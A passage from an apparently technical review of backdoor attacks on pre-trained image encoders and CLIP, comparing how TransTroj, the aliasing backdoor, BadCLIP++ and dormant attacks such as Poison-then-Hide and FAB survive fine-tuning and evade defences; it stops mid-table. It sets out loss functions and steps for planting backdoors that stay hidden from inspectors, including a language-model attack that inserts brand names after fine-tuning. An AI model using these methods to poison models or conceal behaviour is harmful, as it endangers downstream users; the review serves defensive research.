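BadEncoder survived best on the pet dataset, at 81.3% and 75.1% with the two convolutional networks. That dataset has only 3,680 training images, so 20 epochs process about 74,000 images, counting repeats, compared with a million for CIFAR-10. The model therefore has fewer updates in which to forget the backdoor, which may explain part of the difference. Rates on the two Caltech datasets, which are between these two in size, are mostly intermediate, but ResNet-18 on Caltech 101 is a clear exception at 1.0%. Epochs are therefore a poor unit for comparing how well backdoors last on datasets of different sizes.

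NeuBA did badly on ResNet-18, which uses batch normalisation, and much better on the other two networks. This fits the trouble that its inventors, Zhang and colleagues, had with batch normalisation. On Caltech 256, NeuBA's success rate fell from 97.33% after the second epoch of fine-tuning to 46.32% after the twelfth. TransTroj's largest decline in the same comparison was from 99.71% after one epoch to 98.68% after 20.

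The comparison is not entirely fair to NeuBA. Zhang and colleagues designed it for tasks with two classes, and Wang and colleagues extended it to tasks with more. Wang and colleagues also seem to have run it on weaker encoders, since the clean ResNet-18 in the NeuBA comparison reached 60.4% accuracy on pets, against 88.1% in the other two comparisons. BadEncoder was also used outside its original setting, because Jia and colleagues had built it for encoders trained without labels.

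TransTroj also worked on CLIP, succeeding at least 98.85% of the time after full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and the two Caltech datasets, and 100% of the time with a frozen encoder or with written class descriptions.

### Does resemblance explain it?

Wang and colleagues tested the trigger's contribution by keeping the second stage and replacing the optimised trigger with others. They used ResNet-18, with "sunflower" as the target.

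| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 68.8% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| Faint wave pattern | 1.4% | 90.6% | 74.7% |
| Random noise | 1.5% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Optimised for the target | 100% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

Only the optimised trigger worked everywhere, which supports their account. Yet the wave pattern survived well on both Caltech datasets and the patch survived fairly well on CIFAR-100, though nobody had designed either to produce embeddings like a sunflower's. Triggers whose embeddings resemble the target's survive much more reliably, but some triggers evidently survive without that resemblance. When Wang and colleagues made the optimised trigger fainter, limiting each pixel's change to 3 instead of 10, its success rate fell sharply. They attribute this to its embeddings no longer being close to the target's.

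Their results don't include an important control, the trigger's success rate on a model fine-tuned from the clean encoder. The trigger might have some success there, because a pattern optimised to make a clean encoder represent images as sunflowers is already an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image that misleads an unmodified network. Without that success rate, we cannot tell how much of the 98–100% comes from the altered weights and how much from the trigger alone. They also did not vary the number of target-class images in the user's data, which would have tested their explanation most directly.

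Liu and colleagues also make the trigger in their Pre-trained Trojan resemble the target class, by giving it textures typical of that class, so that it carries over to object detection and segmentation.

### The cost of removing it, and the class it needs

If the trigger depends on features that the user needs, removing the backdoor should damage the model. Wang and colleagues tried two simple defences on ResNet-18, with classifying pets as the task and "Samoyed" as the target class.

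Re-initialisation replaces the last few layers of the encoder with random weights before fine-tuning. The backdoor's success rate stayed high until the last four convolutional layers were re-initialised. It then fell from 99.73% to 32.92%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 88.33% to 79.49%. Pruning switches off channels that are mostly inactive on clean images, on the theory that these channels carry the backdoor. With half the channels off, the attack still worked 89.59% of the time, and accuracy had fallen to 76.73%.

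Zhang and colleagues found pruning promising against NeuBA. This difference from TransTroj would make sense if NeuBA's triggers use their own neurons while TransTroj's trigger uses neurons that also respond to dogs, though neither group tested this directly. After re-initialisation that lowered accuracy by nine points, the trigger would still work a third of the time.

TransTroj works only if the user's task includes the target class, although Wang and colleagues call the attack "task-agnostic". A single sunflower trigger worked on three datasets, but all three have a sunflower class. On a task without one, the attacker could not choose the label, and the fine-tuning data would have no sunflower pictures to help preserve the backdoor. As with BadEncoder, one encoder can carry several triggers. With five triggers, each targeting a class in a different task, success rates were between 98.21%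 and 99.98%.

The attacker also needs typical reference photographs. When Wang and colleagues used one picture of a dog instead of the average of ten, the attack failed for some pictures. One had a success rate of 6.43% because the user's model did not recognise it as a dog. BadEncoder has the same weakness.

### The aliasing backdoor

A backdoor can also survive fine-tuning because it sits in layers that change little. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Ban and Dong measured how much each layer's weights changed during fine-tuning in two ResNets and a vision transformer, and found that early layers changed less than late ones. Early layers mostly detect edges and textures, which are much the same across photo collections, so they need little change for a new task.

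Their measure adds up the change over a whole layer, which may exaggerate the trend in a ResNet because its late layers have more weights. But a standard vision transformer, whose blocks are all the same size, showed the trend too. Ban and Dong computed perturbations that disturb a chosen layer of a clean encoder, one without a backdoor, and added them to the inputs of fine-tuned models. Perturbations aimed at the lowest layers caused the most errors after fine-tuning, whereas the middle layers were the best targets on the original pre-training task. This is good evidence that attacks on early layers transfer better to fine-tuned models.

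Yao and colleagues could not get their Latent Backdoor to work in early layers, which do not yet represent anything as specific as a face. *Aliasing Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses the very first layer. The attack exploits the layer's stride, the number of pixels it moves its window between outputs. The stride is 2 in the first layer of a ResNet and often 16 in that of a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches.

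A layer with a stride above 1 in effect computes an output at every position and then discards most of them. Discarding samples can distort a signal, an effect called aliasing. If a row of pixels has the values 10, 90, 10, 90, 10, 90, keeping every second one gives 10, 10, 10, and the stripes vanish. Someone can make the shortened row show anything by changing only the pixels that will be kept, which are half of the original row.

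A normal first layer mixes neighbouring pixels before it discards anything, which dilutes changes to a few of them. The attacker therefore replaces the layer's weights w with

w′ = wP,

where P is a matrix that recombines each pixel with its neighbours. In the simplest version, the altered 3 × 3 window takes its information from only four of its nine pixels. Ordinary images lose a little detail, which networks usually tolerate. In the full version the attacker searches for a P that makes manipulation easy while staying close to the identity matrix, which would change nothing. The search needs no data from the user's task and no retraining, and two arbitrary pictures are enough to guide it. On ResNet-18 it took Wei and colleagues 14 seconds.

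The attacker makes the trigger only after the user has deployed the model. For a source picture x and a picture xₜ of the desired class, the attacker looks for a small change δ that minimises

‖g′(x + δ) − g′(xₜ)‖² + λ‖δ‖²,

where g′ is the altered first layer. If the two outputs match, every later layer receives nearly what it would receive from a real picture of that class. It hardly matters how the user has retrained those layers, because a model that recognises xₜ should give x + δ the same answer. The attacker can pick any class in the user's task and does not have to guess one in advance.

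On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 98.90% of the time after full fine-tuning. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned BadNets and Latent Backdoor networks in the same way, the success rate fell from 99.54% to 23.52% for BadNets and from 95.41% to 24.27% for Latent Backdoor. They also ran a control that is missing for TransTroj, making triggers in the same way for a network with an unaltered first layer. Those triggers succeeded 31.87% of the time, so the altered weights account for about two thirds of the attack's success rate, and an ordinary adversarial perturbation could have achieved the rest.

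They then compared frozen encoders with full fine-tuning on pets, flowers and the two Caltech datasets.

| Network | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77–83% | 70–88% |
| Small vision transformer | 86–95% | 91–97% |

Full fine-tuning did not weaken the attack overall, although success with ResNet-50 on flowers fell from 83% to 70%. Each figure comes from only 100 attack images, so differences of a few points mean little. The ResNet-50 rates are also well below the rate of over 95% that Wei and colleagues report in their summary.

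The triggers leave visible noise, which a person comparing an altered picture with its original would probably notice, more so than a faint fixed trigger. When Wei and colleagues tested the altered pictures on models fine-tuned from clean encoders, the ResNet-50 models still gave 65–77% of them the label of the original picture, and the transformers did so for 78–86%.

Replacing the first layer is an obvious remedy, but it harms the network's performance. When Wei and colleagues gave that layer random weights before fine-tuning, the network failed to learn the task. Replacing it afterwards and retraining for 200 more epochs left accuracy on pets 7.13 points lower for ResNet-50 and 5.48 points lower for the transformer. Smoothing the weights with a filter was less disruptive. One setting cut the attack's success rate on the transformer to 13% and kept 92.37% accuracy, but an attacker who allowed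 for the smoothing when making triggers raised the success rate back to 87%.

### BadCLIP++

Backdoors in models such as CLIP are harder to preserve because users often continue training these models on clean image-caption pairs. As the number of clean pairs grows, their gradients increasingly outweigh those from the few poisoned pairs. BadCLIP++, the attack by Liang and colleagues, is designed to limit this effect by controlling where triggered images fall in the embedding space and how sharply the loss curves around the poisoned weights.

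Liang and colleagues further trained a pre-trained CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of which they had poisoned. The trigger was a small black-and-white pattern like a QR code, covering about 0.5% of the image. They inserted a phrase about the target, "banana", into the existing caption instead of replacing it, which made the poisoned pair harder to spot. They chose pairs whose altered captions, taken together, lay close to the average banana caption.

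Before poisoning anything, they optimise the pattern on the clean encoder. Let vᵢ be the embedding of the i-th triggered image, v̄ the mean of all of them and v* the mean embedding of real banana pictures. Two of the quantities they minimise are

average of ‖vᵢ − v̄‖², which shrinks the cluster of triggered images, and

max(‖v̄ − v*‖² − ε, 0), which pulls its centre to within a set distance of the bananas.

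A third raises the similarity between triggered images and banana captions. This stage does much the same thing as TransTroj's first stage, but it also requires the embeddings of all triggered images to be close together.

An attacker who also controls the training adds two more terms to the loss. The first, an alignment term, keeps each poisoned image close to its caption, and Liang and colleagues argue that a low value of this term goes with low curvature. The second, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that matter for the original task, so the poisoned model stays near the clean one.

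When 0.3% of the 500,000 pairs in the extra training were poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time when CLIP classified ImageNet pictures by written description. CLIP's original training set was far larger than those 500,000 pairs. The success rate was measured before any fine-tuning by a user, and it is weak evidence of persistence because BadNets scored 97.00% in the same test.

The attacks differ more clearly after fine-tuning on clean data. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs reduced the attack success rate to 64.52% for BadNets and 53.21% for BadEncoder, while BadCLIP++ stayed at 99.99%. After CleanCLIP, a form of fine-tuning meant to remove backdoors, the rates were 17.13% for BadNets, 15.23% for BadEncoder and 99.98% for BadCLIP++.

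Much of that persistence depends on the attacker controlling the training. Without the alignment and consolidation terms, which an attacker who only poisons data could not add, BadCLIP++ had a success rate of 98.92% before fine-tuning, 93.41% after ordinary fine-tuning and 81.13% after CleanCLIP. The group's earlier attack, BadCLIP, did better against CleanCLIP, at 89.60%. The more natural captions in BadCLIP++ seem to be the reason, making the attack stealthier but less persistent. When Liang and colleagues added those captions alone to BadCLIP, its success rate after CleanCLIP dropped to 23.95%.

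Attack success also fell when the user kept the encoder frozen and trained a linear head on it. It was 87.43% on ImageNet and 47.80% on CIFAR-10 for BadCLIP++, while BadNets dropped from 97.00% to 0.19% on ImageNet. Forgetting cannot explain these drops, because the encoder's weights had not changed. Carlini and Terzis had the same problem with linear heads. A low success rate after a user adapts a model may therefore mean that the backdoor never transferred to the new head.

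### What the proof assumes

Liang and colleagues describe their analysis as the first proof that a backdoor of this kind persists. The analysis starts from the inequality given earlier, and its main step shows that ⟨∇B, ∇C⟩ is not negative.

Let u be the vector from the average embedding of other classes to that of the bananas, with length m, and let Δ be the gap between the triggered cluster and the bananas. In the space of embeddings, they treat the clean gradient as u and the backdoor gradient as u + Δ. Then

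⟨u, u + Δ⟩ ≥ m² − m‖Δ‖ = m(m − ‖Δ‖),

which is positive if the triggered cluster is closer to the bananas than the bananas are to everything else. Passing from embeddings to weights makes the condition stricter, and m must exceed ‖Δ‖ multiplied by a factor that is large if the embeddings respond much more strongly to some weight changes than to others.

The argument is sound under its assumptions, but they are narrow. It assumes that the clean gradient separates bananas from other classes, so the user's data has to contain bananas. TransTroj has the same requirement. The argument also assumes that the user trains with CLIP's own contrastive loss, not with a new classifier.

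The most restrictive assumption is the trust region. The proof covers a single clean step that is small enough and leaves the weights in a region where the alignment term remains low. Liang and colleagues write that their alignment and consolidation terms enforce this in practice, but those terms apply only during the attacker's training. Nothing in the user's training keeps the weights inside the region over thousands of steps.

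The paper's measurements suggest that the inequality rules out forgetting only when the steps are very small. The largest curvature measured for BadCLIP++ was about 160,000, roughly half that of BadCLIP, and the median cosine between the gradients was 0.05. If the two gradients are equally long, the step size η would have to be below about 0.0000007. Common optimisers rescale each step, so this limit is not directly comparable with an ordinary learning rate.

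The gradients also aligned less often than the theorem predicts. Liang and colleagues looked only at stages of training where the triggered cluster had already shrunk and moved close to the target. In those stages, ∇B and ∇C had a positive inner product in 75% of batches. They attributed the exceptions to batches with poorly separated classes. The mean cosine of 0.035 corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees, nearly perpendicular. Clean training therefore seems mostly to leave the backdoor unchanged, and at most to reinforce it slightly. For BadCLIP the share was 42%, so the new method does make the gradients align more often, as intended.

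The inequality bounds only the loss on triggered images, although Liang and colleagues describe it as a bound on the attack success rate. The 99.99% attack success rate they measured after fine-tuning is much better evidence that the backdoor persists than the proof is.

### Comparing the results

The published success rates come from attackers with different powers and users who trained different parts of the model.

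| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker must know or guess | What the user trains | Success rate | Test by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Released weights | A class in the task | Head only | 95–99.7% | Jia and colleagues |
| BadEncoder | Released weights | A class in the task | All weights | 0.1–81% | Wang and colleagues |
| NeuBA | Released weights | Nothing, but cannot choose the class in advance | All weights | 3–82% | Wang and colleagues |
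| TransTroj | Released weights | A class in the task | All weights | 91–100% | Wang and colleagues |
| Aliasing backdoor | First layer of the released weights, and a new trigger for each image | Nothing before release, then a picture of the desired class | All weights | 70–99% | Wei and colleagues |
| BadCLIP++, poisoning only | 0.3% of image-caption pairs | A class of interest | CLIP, on clean pairs | 81–93% | Liang and colleagues |
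| BadCLIP++, full | The poisoned training run | A class of interest | CLIP, on clean pairs | 96–99.99% | Liang and colleagues |
| BadCLIP++, full | The poisoned training run | A class of interest | Linear head only | 48–87% | Liang and colleagues |

Only the three attacks that Wang and colleagues ran can reasonably be ranked against one another, and even among those, NeuBA started out weaker. TransTroj's 100% and the aliasing backdoor's 98.90% both come from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after full fine-tuning, but TransTroj reuses a fixed pattern while the aliasing backdoor computes a new one for every image.

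BadEncoder's measured success rate can depend heavily on how it is tested. Liang and colleagues froze the encoder, as Jia and colleagues had, but when they used a CLIP model and trained a linear head for ImageNet, BadEncoder's success rate was only 1.38%.

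## Backdoors that stay inactive until the user fine-tunes

TransTroj and BadCLIP++ respond to their triggers from the day the attacker publishes the weights, so an inspector has a response to look for. A dormant backdoor removes that clue. The published model f answers normally even when an image contains the trigger. The hidden response appears only in g, the model that a user makes by fine-tuning f on clean data:

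f(x + t) ≠ y, but g(x + t) = y.

Even an inspector who knew the exact trigger could try it on f and see nothing wrong.

A backdoor can stay inactive until fine-tuning because a network can stop responding to the trigger without losing what it learned. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) examined networks after defences had cut the attack success rate (ASR) to almost zero, and found that the neurons most involved in the backdoor still reacted to triggered images much as before. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) retrained repaired networks for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the false label. Networks repaired by two leading methods regained ASRs of roughly 82% and 85%, while the ASRs of clean networks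 given the same training stayed low.

A user's clean data contains no triggered images, so the attacker must suppress the backdoor in a way that ordinary training will undo. The network can forget the suppression during fine-tuning because nothing in the user's data maintains it, just as nothing maintained BadEncoder's trigger. The difficulty is making the network forget the suppression before it forgets the backdoor.

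### Earlier attempts

*Hibernated Backdoor* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2022) aims to make training on clean images teach the model the backdoor. The attack increases the mutual information between the gradients of clean and triggered images, which measures how much knowing one gradient reduces uncertainty about the other. It alternates this step with training on clean images and on triggered images with correct labels. The correctly labelled triggered images suppress the backdoor response until the user fine-tunes. On handwritten digits, the attack success rate rose from 0.16% before fine-tuning to 98.22% after fine-tuning on clean images.

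The measurements are better evidence than the theory, because two gradients can have high mutual information and still point in different directions. The attack assumes that the attacker has data similar to the user's.

An inspector might check for a backdoor by fine-tuning a copy of the model and then testing it. To defeat this check, Ning and colleagues made a second version whose backdoor activates only after fine-tuning on a particular kind of data, which in their example was digits with white padding. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0.44% after fine-tuning on ordinary digits and 99.84% after fine-tuning on padded ones. When 40% of the digits were padded, it was still only 4.97%.

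In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, Shin and Park (2024) used a simpler method called DeferBad. They planted an ordinary backdoor and then trained only some of the layers to ignore the trigger. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 97.09% to 0.07%, then rose to 94.07% after clean fine-tuning. The user's fine-tuning images were from CIFAR-10 or were distorted versions of CIFAR-10 images, so the task never changed.

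Min and colleagues found that training on the true trigger with correct labels durably removes an ordinary backdoor. Both of these attacks use that kind of training to hide a backdoor instead. The outcomes probably differ because Shin and Park restrict the training to a few layers, while Ning and colleagues combine it with gradient alignment.

FAB, short for Finetuning-activated Adversarial Behaviors, comes from work on language models. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, treat fine-tuning itself as the trigger, so the attacker need not add anything to the model's input later. The attacker repeatedly simulates a user by fine-tuning a copy of the model for a few steps. If θ stands for the published weights and ft(θ) for the weights after this simulated training, the attacker adjusts θ to lower

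L_adv(ft(θ)),

where L_adv is small when the model shows the unwanted behaviour. This is a form of meta-learning, which means training a model for how it will respond to further training. Another term keeps the published model's behaviour close to that of a harmless one. One such model inserted a brand name into 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning and 65.3% after a user trained it on mathematics. The results for FAB on images, given below, come from Jin and colleagues' adaptation of it.

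### The three stages of Poison-then-Hide

Poison-then-Hide, the attack by Jin and colleagues, is meant to work when the user updates every weight and trains on a dataset the attacker has never seen. The attacker still needs a stand-in dataset for the same kind of task, such as public chest X-rays if the target is a pneumonia detector.

The attacker first chooses the trigger. They fine-tune several copies of a clean encoder on the stand-in images to imitate different users. They then search for one faint pattern that makes all these copies predict the target class but leaves the original encoder's outputs unchanged. FAB also simulates users, but to choose the weights rather than the trigger. A trigger made with a single copy worked unreliably, and using more than about five copies improved it little further.

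The attacker then poisons the encoder by training it to do the user's likely task on the stand-in images. Most of these images are clean and correctly labelled, but a small share have the trigger and the target label. Extra loss terms keep the encoder close to the original so that it still works on ordinary photographs.

In the last stage, the attacker hides the model's response to the trigger by continuing to train on triggered images, with a penalty unless another class scores clearly higher than the target class. The attacker then publishes the encoder as a general-purpose model.

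The first stage finds a pattern that already misleads models fine-tuned from a clean encoder, so some of the attack's success may come from an ordinary adversarial perturbation. As with TransTroj, the published results lack the control needed to measure how much. One experiment suggests that the altered weights also matter. When the user's data contained clean, correctly labelled versions of all the images the attacker had poisoned, the ASR fell from 99.65% to zero. A pattern that could mislead any fine-tuned model would probably have kept working.

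### Why the encoder learns the user's task

During poisoning, the network learns the backdoor faster than the task. With a ResNet-50 and RESISC, a dataset of aerial and satellite images in 45 classes, the ASR passed 90% while clean accuracy was still about 20%. Jin and colleagues saved the network at several later points, where the backdoor was about equally strong but clean accuracy differed. Saved versions with higher clean accuracy tended to have a higher ASR after the user's fine-tuning (correlation 0.54).

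Their explanation is that joint training puts the backdoor in the same features as the task. An encoder that cannot yet distinguish a parking lot from a forest has to change a lot during fine-tuning, which can overwrite the backdoor. If the encoder already has useful features for the task, fine-tuning can leave them, and the backdoor, largely intact. Similarly, TransTroj's trigger depends on features that recognise the target class. However, the more accurate versions had also trained for longer on triggered images, which may account for part of the correlation.

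Learning the task is not enough to make the attack work after fine-tuning. Hibernated Backdoor reached 68% accuracy on RESISC during planting, but its ASR after fine-tuning was only 12.30%. The attack also depends on the choice of trigger, since fine-tuning largely erased the response when Jin and colleagues replaced their trigger with random noise, a wave pattern or Latent Backdoor's trigger. They prove bounds on how far fine-tuning moves the weights, but acknowledge that these do not explain why the backdoor comes back.

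### Results after full fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues compared their attack with FAB, Hibernated Backdoor, Latent Backdoor and NeuBA. The table gives the ordinary ASR in per cent after the user trained all the weights on clean images. It omits NeuBA because they counted any error as a success for that attack, whether or not the model predicted a chosen class. In the first five rows, the attacker's and user's images are different samples from the same dataset. In the last three, the user's images come from another dataset, or the test images come from a hospital absent from the user's training data.

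| User's task and network | Poison-then-Hide | FAB | Hibernated | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), ResNet-18 | 54.1 | 52.3 | 53.8 | not reported |
| RESISC, ResNet-50 | 87.1 | 22.4 | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| RESISC, CLIP | 60.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-50 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 50.7 |
| Camelyon17, CLIP | 73.3 | 59.9 | 53.1 | 49.4 |
| UC Merced, ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 25.3 | 19.0 | 5.4 |
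| UC Merced, CLIP | 61.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital, ResNet-50 | 91.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 57.0 |

Poison-then-Hide has its clearest advantage on UC Merced, another collection of aerial images. The attacker had only RESISC pictures, but both datasets include the target class, "parking lot". With ResNet-50, Poison-then-Hide succeeded 94.11% of the time and FAB 25.31%. In a separate comparison over ten runs, the averages were 85.84% and 19.41%. On house numbers, and on Camelyon17 with ResNet-50, the older attacks did almost as well.

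TransTroj was not among the baselines, so these results cannot show which of the two attacks is stronger. TransTroj's success rates after full fine-tuning were often higher, but Wang and colleagues measured them on different datasets and did not try to make the published encoder ignore the trigger.

The evidence that the backdoor is hidden before fine-tuning is weaker than the evidence that it works afterwards. On RESISC, the published ResNet-50 had an ASR of 0.01%, but its clean accuracy was only 2.09%, about chance for 45 classes. A model that cannot do the task yet would rarely choose the target class anyway. Hibernated Backdoor gives a more convincing example on house numbers, where the model was already 70% accurate before fine-tuning and the ASR was 11.65%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

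### Counting the answers that change

At the new Camelyon17 hospital, Latent Backdoor had an ordinary ASR of 57.02% but a Flip-ASR of only 1.89%. The stricter rate leaves out images that already belong to the target class:

Flip-ASR = (non-target images whose answer changes to the target) ÷ (all non-target images).

An invented test set of 100 healthy samples and 100 tumours shows how such a gap can arise. The target is "no tumor". Without the trigger, a model predicts "no tumor" for 89 of the healthy samples and 23 of the tumours, so its accuracy is 83%. If the trigger changes the prediction to "no tumor" for two more tumours, the ordinary ASR is (89 + 23 + 2) ÷ 200, or 57%, while Flip-ASR is 2%.

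Flip-ASR can also understate an attack. In this example, a perfect trigger would score only 77%, because the model already misclassifies 23 tumours. This ceiling may explain part of the drop for Poison-then-Hide at the new hospital, where the rate falls from 91.94% to 71.81% under Flip-ASR. FAB falls from 87.75% to 58.34%. The choice of metric matters less on UC Merced, which has 21 classes, and Poison-then-Hide still has a Flip-ASR of 87.46% there.

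With DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, Flip-ASR was about 40% on both UC Merced and Camelyon17. The best competing method reached 5% on UC Merced and 23% on Camelyon17.

### What the attacker must guess

The attacker has to anticipate both the kind of task and the target class, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack transfers to unrelated tasks. The attack can fail even when the classes are the same. A backdoor prepared with photographs of house numbers had a Flip-ASR of 45.22% when the user fine-tuned on house numbers, but only 0.04% when the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, although the model classified 99.39% of those digits correctly.

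If the attacker's stand-in images come from the right task, the attack can work with much less data than the user has. When the attacker had 3,000 stand-in images and the user had about 200 times as many images, the ASR on house numbers was still 55.29%. In a single run with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, it was 54.98%. Jin and colleagues did not test a user who freezes the encoder and trains only a head. In that case, the suppression inside the encoder might never wear off.

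### Seven defences

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences on the RESISC task. They ran CLIP-Inspector on CLIP, DeDe on both CLIP and ResNet-50, and the other five on ResNet-50.

| Defence | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger for each class | Flagged none of 5 hidden models and 1 of 5 fine-tuned ones, with the wrong target class |
| DECREE | Reconstructs a trigger from the encoder | Flagged none of the 10 |
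| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that clean images rarely activate | Pruning before the user's fine-tuning lowered the final ASR from 87% to 60% |
| MIMIC | Retrains the encoder to imitate a clean one | ASR below 4%, then 7–47% after more clean fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Rejects suspicious images | Rejected 79–89% of clean images |
| MARTINI | Retrains on reconstructed triggers with correct labels | ASR of 82% after clean fine-tuning |
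| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs faint triggers and retrains on them | Flagged all 5 CLIP models and cut the ASR to 2% |

Neural Cleanse and DECREE also missed most of the fine-tuned models, even though the backdoor was active by then. Both methods look for compact triggers, while this attack's trigger covers the whole image. Their failure to detect the backdoor while it was inactive is therefore little evidence that the hiding stage worked.

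MIMIC worked best when it imitated a truly clean encoder and the defender applied it after the user's fine-tuning. The attack success rate then returned only to 6.70%. But a user with a trustworthy clean encoder could have started from that one instead.

CLIP-Inspector was the clear success, and clean accuracy stayed at 95.07%. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) designed it for a different kind of attack, in which CLIP's encoders stay frozen and the backdoor sits in a small added network. In their tests, it correctly classified 47 of 50 models. It searches for faint patterns across the whole image, which suits Poison-then-Hide's trigger. Jin and colleagues seem to have run it after the backdoor had become active, because the accuracy they report matches that of their fine-tuned CLIP models. If so, their result doesn't show whether it can find a dormant backdoor in a freshly downloaded encoder.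 They also do not report whether the repair survives further fine-tuning.

Gloaguen and colleagues advise users to check a model's security again after fine-tuning it, instead of relying on tests of the published version. For language models, they also suggest adding noise to the weights or storing them at lower precision, which can bring out a dormant behaviour with less computation than fine-tuning.

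## Triggers that carry over to object detection and segmentation

The backdoors described so far make a model give a wrong label to a whole image, but many downstream tasks need more than one label per image. In object detection, the model gives each object it finds a bounding box, a class and a confidence score. In instance segmentation, it also marks the pixels that belong to each object. Users commonly build both kinds of model on an encoder that somebody else trained to classify images, so the models could inherit any backdoor in it.

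Researchers have studied triggers that carry over to detection and segmentation much less than attacks on classifiers. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still names classification as the most studied target, partly because standard benchmarks make those experiments easy to run and repeat. *BadDet* (2022) proposed four backdoor attacks on detectors, but they poison the detector's own training data, which an attacker who only publishes an encoder cannot do. Liu and colleagues studied this harder case in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, a 2023 preprint that the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published in 2025.

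### Why a classifier's trigger fails in a detector

A classifier such as ResNet-50 computes features at each position of a coarse grid laid over the image, averages them and passes the average to the head. Faster R-CNN, the detector in most of the experiments below, uses the grid of features to propose regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region from the features inside it rather than from an average over the whole image. It can also label a region "background", meaning it contains no object.

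Suppose, for illustration, that the grid has 49 positions and a model outputs "banana" when the average evidence for a banana is above 0.5. A trigger that adds 40 units of evidence raises the average over the whole grid to about 0.8, so the classifier outputs "banana" wherever those units fall. But the detector classifies the region around the trigger from perhaps four positions. If only one of the 40 units falls there, the average is 0.25 and the detector outputs no detection.

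BadNets, an ordinary poisoning attack, pastes a patch onto photographs of many different things and assigns the target label to each whole picture. Liu and colleagues argue that the network then associates the label with the patch and its surroundings together, and only weakly with the patch itself. They also argue that classification and detection rely on different high-level features, so a detector may not use a response that the encoder learned for classification.

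The attack is object generation, one of the possible attacks on detectors. The attacker places the trigger anywhere in a picture, and the detector is meant to draw a box around it and label it as the target class. In segmentation, the model is also meant to mark the trigger's pixels as that class. The attack could make a car brake for an object that isn't there, but it does not hide real objects such as pedestrians.

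### A trigger with the texture of a banana

Liu and colleagues looked for features that both tasks use among low-level ones such as colour and texture. Earlier research had shown that image classifiers rely heavily on texture and still perform well when a picture is cut into patches and shuffled. Liu and colleagues therefore take an arbitrary picture, such as Hello Kitty, and repaint it with the texture of the target class using style transfer, a technique that can also make a photograph look like a painting.

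Style transfer needs a measure of texture that ignores where things are in the picture, and a Gram matrix provides one. Each layer of an image network has many channels, and each channel responds to some visual feature at every position of a grid. For two channels c and c′, the matrix has the entry

G(c, c′) = (1/N) Σ F(p, c) F(p, c′), with the sum over all positions p,

where F(p, c) is the response of channel c at position p and N is the number of values in the layer. The entry is large when the two features tend to occur in the same places.

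For example, a grid might have four positions, one channel that responds to yellow and one that responds to smooth surfaces. If both channels have the responses 1, 1, 0, 0, multiplying them at each position and adding the products gives 2. Shuffling the positions changes the layout of the picture but not this sum. If the "smooth" channel instead has the responses 0, 0, 1, 1, the sum is zero. This second picture has as much yellow and smoothness as the first, but no smooth yellow surfaces like a banana's.

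Liu and colleagues train a small network to generate the trigger by minimising

L = L_content + α L_style.

L_style is the squared difference between the trigger's Gram matrices and those of a target-class photograph, averaged over 40 photographs. L_content compares higher-level features of the trigger with those of the original picture, so that the Hello Kitty figure keeps its shape. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Both terms use features from VGG-16, which is not one of the networks under attack, so this stage does not require the victim's encoder. TransTroj's trigger, by contrast, matches the target class in the embedding space of the encoder under attack.

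### Training on a blank background

Liu and colleagues use what they call context-free training to stop the network from relying on the trigger's surroundings. They place the trigger on an empty white image, at a random size and position, and label the image "banana", so the network can learn the label only from the trigger.

Liu and colleagues add 1,300 images of the same cartoon on a white background, all labelled "banana", which amount to 0.1% of ImageNet's training set. An average ImageNet class has only about 1,280 images, so these would make up roughly half of the banana class, and anyone who browsed it would notice them. They describe an attacker who poisons only some of the training data, but the method seems better suited to a publisher who trains the encoder and keeps the dataset private.

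### Results with a frozen encoder

In the main test, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the poisoned ImageNet data. They then froze it and trained the rest of a Faster R-CNN detector on 10% of the available clean images. The trigger was 80 pixels wide and covered about 3.5% of a test picture. The table gives the ASR with "banana" as the target and ImageNet pictures for both tasks.

| Attack | Share of training images poisoned | Classification | Detection |
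|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.1% | 81.75% | 0.01% |
| BadNets | 10% | 99.99% | 0.03% |
| SIG | 0.1% | 99.83% | 1.32% |
| Blended | 10% | 99.99% | 9.37% |
| Input-aware | 10% | 96.67% | 1.45% |
| WaNet | 10% | 96.44% | 0.00% |
| Pre-trained Trojan | 0.1% | 100% | 88.20% |

An attack's success in classification does not predict its success in detection. BadNets failed in the detector even when the attacker poisoned a hundred times as many images as Pre-trained Trojan needed.

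The detector built on the Pre-trained Trojan encoder had a mean average precision (mAP) of 53.72% on clean images, compared with 54.76% for one built on a clean encoder. This standard score reflects how well a detector finds objects, labels them and places boxes around them.

Liu and colleagues then used COCO, an image dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, for the user's task. The encoder had still been trained only on ImageNet.

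| Target class | Detection ASR | Segmentation ASR |
|---|---|---|
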